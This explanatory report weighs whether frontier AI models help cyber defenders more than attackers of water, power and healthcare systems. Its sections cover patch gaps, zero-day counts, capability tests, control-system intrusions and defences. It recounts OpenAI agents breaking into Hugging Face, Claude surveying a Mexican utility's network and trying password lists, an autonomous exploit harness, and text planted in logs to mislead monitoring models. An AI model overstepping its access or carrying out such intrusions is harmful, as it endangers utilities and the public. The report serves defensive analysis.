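Two US government programmes go beyond model access. The White House and Texas are starting Project Watershed 250, a pilot to protect local water utilities. The Energy Department's Project Armor, described in MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid*, will spend five years assessing important energy sites and upgrading their digital and physical security. Five years is much longer than frontier models' four-month lead over open-weight models, but it matches the pace at which substations replace their equipment.

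## Are defenders finding the flaws before attackers?

Defenders are first on a given machine only if someone finds the flaw, the maintainer fixes it and the owner installs the fix before an attacker has a working exploit. Defenders can therefore be first on some machines but not on others with the same flaw. Suppose an attacker studies the public fix for the sensor-message component and has an exploit ready on 2 March, the day after the release. A web service that updated itself overnight is safe, but the substation will be vulnerable until its planned outage 13 months later.

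Outsiders can follow the defenders' side of this race fairly well, and the attackers' side hardly at all:

| Event | What outsiders can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A defender finds the flaw | Report dates that some programmes publish | Flaws that are still private |
| The maintainer releases a fix | The release date and, for open source, the changed code | Whether the fix removes the whole flaw |
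| Owners install the fix | Scans of office computers and internet servers | Most controllers and medical devices |
| An attacker finds the flaw | Traces in tools that investigators happen to discover | Almost everything else |
| An attacker has a working exploit | Exploit code that somebody publishes | Private exploits |
| An attack begins | The first attack that somebody notices and reports | Earlier attacks that nobody noticed |

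Researchers usually have to estimate even the date when defenders learned of a flaw. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, uses the time between a vendor's reserving a CVE number and the publication of the record. A vendor reserves the number once it has accepted a report or confirmed the flaw, so it must have known for at least that long. Attackers leave no comparable record of when they found a flaw. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, counts a zero-day only if somebody exploited it before a patch was available, so its figures exclude a flaw that a spy agency has found and is saving for later.

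### What attackers have done with models

In the best-documented case of models finding unknown flaws and using them in real break-ins, the attacker was a group of OpenAI agents rather than a criminal. The agents broke into Hugging Face and other systems in July. According to Lbath and colleagues, they found and exploited the flaws over days to weeks, and both Hugging Face and the independent evaluator METR confirmed this. The incident shows that models can do this to live systems, but it isn't evidence of how many criminals use them that way.

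The first criminal case came to light in May. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a zero-day exploit that criminals planned to use on a large scale. It bypassed the second login step in a popular open-source tool for managing computers over the web, though attackers would still have needed a valid username and password. The developer had written an exception into the login check that trusted something it shouldn't have. A fuzzer would probably miss such a logic flaw. Google warned the maintainer and may have stopped the attack before it started.

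The zero-day is confirmed, but the use of AI is inferred from the exploit's code, which had long instructional comments, a tidy textbook style and an invented severity score, all typical of a language model. Google has "high confidence" that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The evidence is much stronger that it helped write the exploit, because a criminal could have found the flaw by hand and then asked a model for the script.

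Google can also see what people type into its own model, Gemini. One group, which Google calls UNC2814, asked Gemini to act as an expert on routers and look for flaws in device firmware that an attacker could use without logging in. Another, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits. The prompts show what the groups wanted, but not whether they got a usable new flaw. Google can't see the prompts of groups that run open-weight models on their own computers.

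In early September, Google had seen no fully autonomous attack system in use against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). By November it had seen one, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The system, exploit_agent, was on a server that an attacker had left open to the internet. It is a harness connected to several models. It compares versions of popular web applications from before and after a security fix, works out the flaw, writes an exploit and runs it, with no person involved.

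The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The stolen data shows that the operator had broken into systems, but not that they used exploit_agent to do it, because the same server held scripts for guessing passwords, which they could have used instead. The harness starts from a published fix and exploits the patch gap, so a defender has already found every flaw it uses.

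On 13 November the FBI confirmed a wider set of attacks, warning that various attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source agent framework for testing security, since at least August. Their targets included energy and healthcare organisations. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), the bureau says ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once. Such tools can find and exploit simple flaws, but the attacks Google describes still rely on stolen passwords and unpatched systems, so they are weak evidence that attackers are finding new flaws before defenders do.

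Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, a worrying rise from an average of 8 a month in 2025. Tarre (2026), in *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks*, gives the yearly totals as 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025, and notes that they can change as old incidents come to light. A jump from 8 to 22 is too large to be chance if the attacks are independent, but they may not be, because one group can use several flaws in a single campaign. August is also only one month, and the count doesn't show how the attackers found the flaws. By early November, Lbath and colleagues had found no source that attributed a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents.

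### The test on a simulated company network

Capability tests show what attackers could do if they had the best models without restrictions. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The models had to get from an ordinary machine with no login credentials to the administrator's password data in the research department (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

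| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts and adds that an unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had spent five months building the network and expected no model released in 2026 to get through it. In April, AISI had found that Mythos Preview completed an easier, weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts.

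Several conditions made the December test easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the outer machines.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
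- The software lacked the security updates released from September onwards.

However, Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. But the test does not prove that they could reliably breach a well-defended organisation or avoid detection by a good security team.

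The security company Irregular tests the search for unknown flaws more directly than Zero Energy, which tests breaking into a network. Irregular uses real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14 to 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". An attacker with a model like GPT-6 Astra could therefore expect to find new flaws, but not in every target.

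### How soon do attacks begin?

CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws does not show attacks starting sooner after a flaw becomes public. Such a change might be expected if attackers were already using frontier AI models widely. Among flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay from record to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. CISA listed 24 to 30% of each year's flaws on or before the date of the record, with no trend over time.

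Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, measures how long after a patch the first known attack comes. Its average was 63 days for 2018 and 2019 but only 5 days for 2023, and its estimate for 2025 is −7 days. The negative number means that, on average, attacks began a week before the patch.

Both can be true of the same attacks, because a few that begin in secret long before the patch can make the average negative even if most attackers wait for the patch. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws. For seven of them, attacks begin 3 days after the patch, and for the other three they begin 30 days before it. The average is (7 × 3 − 3 × 30) ÷ 10, or −6.9 days, but the median is 3 days after the patch, and 30% of the attacks began before it.

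The two measures also have different start and end points. Mandiant counts from the patch to the first observed attack. Lbath and colleagues count from the CVE record to CISA's listing, and CISA usually can't list a flaw until someone has noticed an attack and the flaw has a CVE number. An attack that began 30 days before the CVE record might therefore be counted as starting on day zero.

A third measure seems to show a collapse. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) uses a European database of 1,632 exploited flaws, in which the average time to exploitation falls from 3.9 years for flaws published in 2018 to 5 days for those published in 2026. Much of this fall comes from the method:

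- The database dates exploitation by when the flaw entered the catalogue, and such catalogues are recent. CISA started its own in November 2021, so a flaw from mid-2018 that criminals used within a week could still appear there as taking more than three years.
- The data end on 1 July 2026. A flaw published that June can't have taken longer than a month, because slower attacks hadn't happened yet.

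The Glasswing study avoids the second problem by including a flaw only after it has been public for the full 60 or 90 days. Lbath and colleagues similarly stop at records from mid-July. As a result, their 2026 figures miss the zero-days Google counted in August, as well as the PHP and Java flaws.

Most of the fall in Mandiant's figure also happened before models were finding flaws in real software, so AI can't explain it. Public exploit code took longer to appear in 2026, with a median of five days after the CVE record, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025. Perhaps exploit writers can't keep up with twice as many records. Attackers don't usually publish their exploits, so these dates are weak evidence of how fast attackers work.

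Lbath and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the unchanged figures. One is that defenders have absorbed more findings, and more serious ones, without slowing down. The other is that attackers aren't yet using models at scale, or are using them in ways that the catalogues don't capture. The records aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

The first reading fits the time vendors take to release a fix, which has also stayed about the same. It's less convincing for the time to attack, since defenders don't control when attackers start. The second reading explains that better, and both could be right.

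A median also doesn't measure how many attacks there are. If attackers used 20 flaws one month and 40 the next, with the same delays, the median wouldn't change. Google's August count may be an early sign of such an increase.

### Are there few flaws or many?

Finding a flaw first helps only if an attacker would otherwise have used it. This depends on how many other flaws the attacker could use instead.

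Suppose defenders have found 300 flaws in the software a utility uses, and attackers pick at random from all its flaws. The share of attackers' picks that defenders have already fixed is the number of flaws found times the share of those fixed, divided by the total number of flaws. The table uses the fix rates of Patch the Planet (24%) and Google's Big Sleep (94%).

| Flaws in total | 24% of the 300 fixed | 94% of the 300 fixed |
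|---|---|---|
| 400 | 18% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 28% |

With 1,000 flaws and the low fix rate, defenders have closed 72, and attackers can still exploit 93% of the flaws they pick. With 400 flaws and the high fix rate, defenders have closed 282, and attackers can still exploit only about 30% of their picks. In both rows, the higher fix rate closes almost four times as many flaws. Maintainers can raise that rate even though nobody knows the total number of flaws.

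Real attackers don't pick flaws at random. If they use models similar to the defenders', they will tend to find the same easy flaws, so more of their picks will be closed than the table suggests. If they work from published fixes, as exploit_agent does, they choose flaws that count as closed here but are still open on machines without the update.

The security writer Bruce Schneier asked whether flaws are sparse or plentiful. If they're plentiful, attackers will use another when one is fixed. If they're sparse, every repair takes something valuable from attackers, and the current surge of findings will end once models have searched the existing code. Jake Williams of the security company Hunter Strategy leans toward thinking they're sparse. He expects more old flaws to surface, but "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit", The Vanguard USA reports.

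Older studies disagree on whether mature software runs out of flaws to find. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Rescorla, which found no clear depletion, and a 2006 study of OpenBSD by Ozment and Schechter, which found a decline after years of audits. Such declines are hard to interpret. The TCP flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD this year had already been there for eight years when the 2006 study appeared. The auditors may have been running out of flaws that people could find, while many remained for a better method to find.

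This can happen with models too. Suppose one scan of the pumping station's software finds 50 flaws, a second scan of the same size with the same model finds 25 new ones, and a third finds about 12. If the yield keeps halving, the total will approach 100. But that total includes only the flaws this model can find, and next year's model may find 40 more.

The number of CVE records rises when more people search, so the number of flaws found for a fixed amount of searching would be better evidence of whether flaws are running out. Because CVE records and finds of old, severe flaws have both risen this year, Lbath and colleagues see no sign so far that flaws are running out in the code they could date. That counts against an early end to the surge, but one year of data, from a period when models were improving rapidly, isn't enough to show how many flaws there are.

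Fixing one flaw can also lead to another. Within two days of its October release, the PHP project had to warn of a related flaw that affected fully updated versions. New flaws also arrive as programmers add code, so the total number of flaws falls only if defenders remove them faster.

It may be easier to avoid adding flaws in the first place. Memory-safe languages check a program's memory use automatically, so a mistake like a missing length check can't overwrite neighbouring data. Google writes more and more of Android's new code in these languages, and memory errors fell from 76% of the flaws in the Android platform in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. Lbath and colleagues rate the use of memory-safe languages as the best-supported of the fifteen measures they examined, but writing new code in them does little to protect the old C code in a pump controller.

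A harsher argument, against searching at all, had become much weaker by summer 2026. Tom's Hardware raises the possibility that the PHP flaws were effectively harmless until researchers used AI to make them exploitable. If no attacker would ever have managed that, the search created the danger. This argument might have been fair in 2024, when people who knew about the problem couldn't find a way to attack it. But by summer 2026, several research teams with similar models had working exploits within weeks.

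### Who has the easier task?

Defenders' best advantage is that they can search code before they release it. The SQLite flaw that Big Sleep found in 2024 never reached an official release, so users had no update to install and attackers had no fix to study. When defenders find a flaw after release, success depends on someone installing the update before attackers exploit the flaw.

Vendors also have the source code of products that attackers see only in compiled form, and some have had early access to the strongest models. These advantages seem to have helped. Vendors have issued more CVE records for their own software this year, and Lbath and colleagues conclude from this growth that code owners have probably gained the most from models so far. The advantage is smaller for open-source components because attackers can read the same code.

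Attackers, however, need only one flaw that works. In the table's better case, 71% of the flaws they pick are already closed, but an attacker with five randomly chosen flaws still has about an 83% chance that at least one is open (1 − 0.705⁵). Attackers can also ignore flaws that are hard to use and targets that are well defended.

Attackers also avoid most of the work a maintainer does on each finding. They can have an agent try 100 candidates on a private copy of the program and discard the 95 that fail, and they don't have to support the exploit for ten years.

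Good design can shift these odds in defenders' favor. An attacker who needs three separate flaws, for example to get through a browser, an operating system and a control system, succeeds only if all three are open. The chance that three randomly picked flaws are all open is 2.6% in the better case, but 80% in the worse case of 1,000 flaws and few fixes. This is one reason to divide systems into compartments even when nobody can find every flaw.

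Attackers also have practical problems. In September, Google named the cost of the best models and the computing power to run them as one of the main barriers. Some attackers get around this by stealing access. Mandiant dealt with cases in which thieves ran up charges of more than $100,000 a day on victims' accounts, and underground shops now resell access to frontier models. The new attack frameworks are fast but noisy, so a defender who is watching has a good chance of noticing them, but many hospitals and small utilities have nobody watching at night.

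OpenAI calls the present period the "Defender's Window", the time in which defenders can use the best models before attackers have anything comparable. This helps protect browsers that update themselves far more than it helps protect substations. Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", but engineers can't do that at a substation while its controller is in service.

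## How much of the danger to essential services comes from software flaws?

If a contractor has connected the pumping station's controller to the internet through a mobile modem and nobody has set a password, an attacker can stop the pump without exploiting the missing length check. He can open the manufacturer's programming software and connect as an engineer would. All the programs involved work as intended, so a scan of their code would find nothing to fix.

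### Ways in that need no coding mistake

Attackers of essential services often use passwords to get in. A manufacturer may ship every device with the same default password, which anyone can look up. Attackers can also steal an employee's password and log in with it.

The protocols that industrial devices use to communicate are another common weakness. Many date from when OT was isolated, and a controller that uses one of them executes any correctly formed command, whichever machine sends it.

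Some of these weaknesses are close to coding flaws. The default password of one controller brand has its own CVE record, and Forescout's harness found an access point with administrator credentials that the owner can't change. A model can spot such passwords by reading the manufacturer's code. But it can't tell whether a particular waterworks has changed a default password, because that depends on the device's settings.

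### The attacks on water controllers

In November 2023, attackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard began taking over controllers made by Unitronics, including one at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, CISA and other agencies, reports that they took over at least 75 devices. A security executive quoted in SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* said the attackers used default passwords and put political messages on the operators' screens.

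Since at least March 2026, another Iranian-affiliated group has attacked controllers from Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric, Siemens and possibly others. According to the FBI, CISA and other agencies, the group used the manufacturers' programming software to connect to misconfigured controllers on the internet. At one US site, it loaded an altered program that kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions for staying within safe limits. Some of the group's changes also disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns.

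A larger wave of attacks hit US water utilities in late July. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) describes attackers who changed the network addresses and passwords of two Rockwell controller models, so operators could no longer monitor or control their equipment. The attackers had to switch on password protection to do this, which suggests some of the controllers had none. Some utilities reported flooding or a loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. CISA (2026) reports that some residents had to boil their water.

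CISA later counted more than 100 targeted systems, commonly controllers connected directly to a mobile modem, according to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. One utility can have several such systems, so the count doesn't mean 100 utilities were targeted, as some headlines reported. The city of Plymouth, Minnesota, alone found compromised controllers at 16 sites.

Homeland Security News Wire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* explains that utilities use these modems because many have small staffs, and a remote connection lets one employee watch a distant tank or a vendor diagnose a fault without a visit. The FBI and EPA also noticed that several victims had similar network set-ups, supplied by outside firms. A contractor who repeats one bad set-up at 50 waterworks spreads it much as a flawed free software component spreads through the products that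 use it.

Investigators haven't found or published the cause of every incident. The water authority in Clayton County, Georgia, was still waiting for findings when AJC's *Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?* (2026) appeared in August. Zorz (2026), in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, reports that a British power plant shut down for four days in July, and how the attackers got in was still not public a month later. The British government called the plant a small-scale generator and saw no risk to the wider energy system, according to LBC's *UK power generator forced to shut down for four days*.

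### Break-ins that did use flaws

Some of the most serious intrusions into essential services began with software flaws, though flaws would seem almost irrelevant if we looked only at the water attacks.

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state group that hid in US communications, energy and water networks, in some cases for at least five years. According to a February 2024 advisory from US and allied agencies, the group usually got in through a flaw in a router, firewall or similar device facing the internet. Some flaws were zero-days and others already had fixes. Once inside, the group used stolen administrator credentials to move through the networks. Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against telephone companies, also got in through network equipment. In August 2025, agencies from the US and other countries said the campaign had succeeded through publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses,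 and that they had seen no zero-days.

Hospitals have suffered from attacks that exploited software flaws and from attacks that used stolen credentials. In 2017, the WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts through a Windows flaw that already had a fix. In 2024, criminals paralysed Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of US healthcare. Its parent company's chief executive told Congress that the attackers had used stolen credentials on a remote-access portal that didn't require a second login step.

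| Incident | Way in | Could a scan of the code have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry in English hospitals, 2017 | Windows flaw with an available fix | Yes, before Windows was released |
| Unitronics controllers, 2023 | Exposed controllers, default passwords | No, unless the maker had removed the default password |
| Water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, 2024 | Remote login to the control software | Probably not |
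| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Stolen credentials | No |
| Volt Typhoon | Known and unknown flaws in network equipment | Often, if the makers had scanned first |
| Salt Typhoon | Known flaws in network equipment | Often, before release; later, only with faster patching |
| US controllers, March to July 2026 | Exposed, poorly protected controllers | No |
| British generator, July 2026 | Not public | Unknown |

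Attackers got in through software flaws in three of the eight cases in the table, but we can't estimate the overall share from these cases because they are well known rather than randomly sampled. The share also depends on whether we measure the number of devices or the potential damage. The exposed controllers far outnumber the devices affected by the firewall flaws, but a group that spends five years inside power and telephone networks could do more damage than the disruption of a hundred water sites.

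The table also ignores that attackers can switch to another route when one closes. Suppose 30% of small waterworks have a controller on the internet without a proper password and, independently, 10% have a flaw that an outsider can reach. An attacker can get into 37% of them (1 − 0.7 × 0.9). Repairing every flaw lowers this to 30%, while setting proper passwords lowers it to 10%. Once the passwords are set, all the remaining danger comes from flaws. Scanning for flaws therefore matters most for operators that have already fixed the simpler weaknesses, as many telephone and power companies presumably have.

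### A water utility in Mexico

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations, including the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility, with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reconstructs the utility intrusion from more than 350 files, mostly malicious scripts that the models wrote. Gambit Security recovered the files and investigated the case with Dragos.

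The attacker was already in the utility's office network in January when he asked Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that passed data between the office and the industrial equipment, identified it as important without any hint, and looked for ways through it to the equipment. It then tried a long list of likely passwords on the server's login page, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

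The attacker apparently had no prior interest in industrial equipment and knew little about it. A person without that knowledge might have passed over the server as an ordinary machine. But the models used publicly documented techniques throughout, and Dragos concludes that current models give attackers no new capabilities specific to industrial systems. That conclusion is more credible because Dragos sells protection for such systems and would gain more from the opposite one. Dragos also advises operators to use monitoring as well as firewalls and passwords, and it has a clearer interest in giving that advice.

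Attackers are also using models against the controllers themselves. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), by NSA, CISA and other agencies, describes AI-written scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, that can read and change a controller's memory. The attackers look for controllers on the internet with default passwords or known flaws. The agencies believe this is mostly reconnaissance and preparation so far. The approach relies on weak settings and the patch gap, and doesn't need a zero-day like the one criminals probably developed with AI in May.

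### Two tests on industrial systems

The consulting firm Booz Allen built an isolated imitation of a manufacturing plant in Virginia, with hundreds of devices, including real controllers and a robotic arm. It gave frontier models only the boundaries of the networks, with no code, engineering documents or guidance on operational technology (OT). Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that the models met all eight objectives, the last of which was to take control of the arm and move it. In one run, a model got past the outer defences and was acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The models needed a person's approval before anything physical happened.

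The models wrote some working exploits, but they succeeded mostly through the devices' own protocols and default passwords. A perfect scan of every program in the plant would therefore have left most of their routes open. The result also depends on the plant Booz Allen chose to build. Repeating the test with every default password changed would show how much of the models' success came from those passwords.

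Some of the plant's defences slowed the models down. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and a local setting blocked an attempt to start a motor remotely. The most damaging weakness was probably a single gateway with open connections to 14 devices. A model that got into the gateway could reach all of them at once.

The security company Frenos asked ten AI models only to plan attacks. It gave them information about imaginary targets and asked for the steps to a given goal. In 2,520 attempts to write a complete plan, the three best models succeeded 89.5 to 92.9% of the time, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Frenos acknowledges that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have, and that the test doesn't show they could choose a target or carry out an attack alone.

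The best open-weight model produced a good plan in only 36.2% of attempts, but if those attempts were independent, five tries would produce at least one good plan about 89% of the time (1 − 0.638⁵). An attacker would still have to recognise the good plan, and trying a bad one on a real network could alert the defenders. However, Frenos used a simple harness, and according to Sabin's *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (2026), its co-founder said a better one could have improved the results.

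Booz Allen and Frenos both sell security services, so they can profit from alarming results. Still, their findings fit the Mexican case, in which AI reduced the time and expertise the attacker needed but provided no new way in. Experts at other security companies, which have a similar commercial interest, told Sabin much the same in August.

### What else can models do for defenders?

Booz Allen's models mapped a network and matched its devices to known weaknesses, which a defender also needs to do for an inventory. The five agencies that warned about the Siemens controllers recommend an inventory as the first step. A model could combine purchase records, network diagrams and maintenance reports into one list of devices, then mark those with old firmware.

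But it can't list a device that appears in none of them. CISA warns that operators, vendors and contractors have installed undocumented modems that routine scans of a utility's internet connections may miss. A search of the whole internet can catch some of these. Saman Zonouz of Georgia Tech told AJC that he and his colleagues used an automated scanner to find thousands of exploitable controllers worldwide, in work they published in 2024. The utility could also ask its mobile provider which SIM cards it is paying for, though a contractor may be paying for some of them.

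A model can also review settings. It could read the firewall's rules and point out the one that lets any address reach the pump controller, or compare the controller's current program with a trusted copy and explain the differences. That comparison would have caught the altered program that overrode the safe limits, if someone had kept a trusted copy. This kind of review is also much safer than testing the live equipment, because the model needs only exported files.

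A penetration test, an authorised attack on one's own systems, checks whether an attacker could combine these weaknesses to get in. It could have revealed that one gateway gave access to 14 devices, which nobody would learn from studying each device separately. The test can disturb a running plant, so it has to be done on a test system or during a planned outage.

The evidence on detection is mixed. Lbath and colleagues cite a vendor whose model-based system had 80% precision over 120 days of real use, so about one alarm in five was false. In one scenario from another study, models that sorted alerts missed at least 40% of those caused by an attack. An attacker can also plant text in a log file to mislead the model that reads it.

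Simple rules may do better in a plant, where network traffic is much more regular than in an office. A rule can flag a change to a controller's program at 3 a.m. without a work order, and this doesn't require a language model. Responding is harder. If an attack can take 16 minutes, a technician who is asleep will arrive too late, but a system that automatically disconnects the controller may itself interrupt the water supply.

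### How does scanning compare with other defences?

Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 defences. A strong grade requires a measured security benefit in large-scale use, confirmed by a second organisation or over several years. A moderate grade requires only a measured result on real software. All other evidence gets a weak grade, including any result reported only by a company that sells the defence.

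| Defence | Evidence | Best measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Strong | Memory errors fell from 76% to below 20% of flaws in Android |
| Scanning one's own code | Moderate | Three vendors released many times more fixes |
| Removing unneeded code and functions | Moderate | Tailored kernels had 50 to 85% less to attack |
| Compartmentalisation | Moderate | Reports of one kind of Chrome flaw fell from nine to two in six months |
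| Isolating systems that can't be patched | Weak | None |
| Least privilege | Weak | None |
| Detecting intruders with language models | Weak | One vendor's 80% precision |

Compartmentalisation divides a system so that breaking into one part doesn't give an attacker access to the rest. Chrome, for example, keeps each website's data in a separate process. Least privilege means giving each person and program only the rights they need, so that someone who steals a password for the billing system can't use it to start a pump.

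The grades rate the evidence for the defences, not the defences. The measures that would have stopped most of the July attacks, disconnecting controllers and restricting who may use them, belong to families with weak grades. Their benefit hasn't been measured, but a remote attacker can't log in to a controller that no outside network can reach. A waterworks would be mistaken to prefer scanning because it has a higher grade.

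The evidence behind the moderate grade for scanning is also limited. It shows more fixes, which is a good sign, but not how many flaws remain or whether customers suffered fewer break-ins. No study in the collection tested any of the 15 defences against an attacker who uses language models.

These defences also fall to different people. A manufacturer can scan its code, adopt memory-safe languages and stop shipping default passwords, which protects customers even if they never hear about it. The operator of a small waterworks can't do any of that, but she can follow CISA's advice, given in Security Affairs' *CISA Warns Water Utilities*, to route remote access through a gateway or something similar. On some controllers, she can also turn a physical switch to "run", which blocks changes to the program and costs nothing.

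### Running the pumps by hand

Manual operation and good backups help whether the attacker used a zero-day or a default password. According to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*, a well that fills the water tower in Braham, Minnesota, stopped working properly in July. City workers disconnected the affected equipment, restored its software from a backup and had the plant running again within 90 minutes. Nobody lost water, because the tower usually holds enough for two days. Plymouth disconnected its compromised controllers from the mobile network and switched to manual operation.

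The FBI and EPA found that the damage to each utility depended partly on whether it could do this, and they advise operators to practise it. Utilities also need a copy of each controller's program, stored where an intruder can't change it. They have to check the copy before using it, because a backup made after the break-in may contain the attacker's changes.

Manual operation takes a lot of people. If one worker can look after four of Plymouth's 16 sites, the city needs four workers on every shift, or 12 a day. The city could manage that for a weekend but not for the months a vendor may need to fix a flaw. The other services are harder to run by hand. Nurses can set many drips by hand, but only for as many patients as they can watch, and nobody can connect a city's telephone calls by hand.
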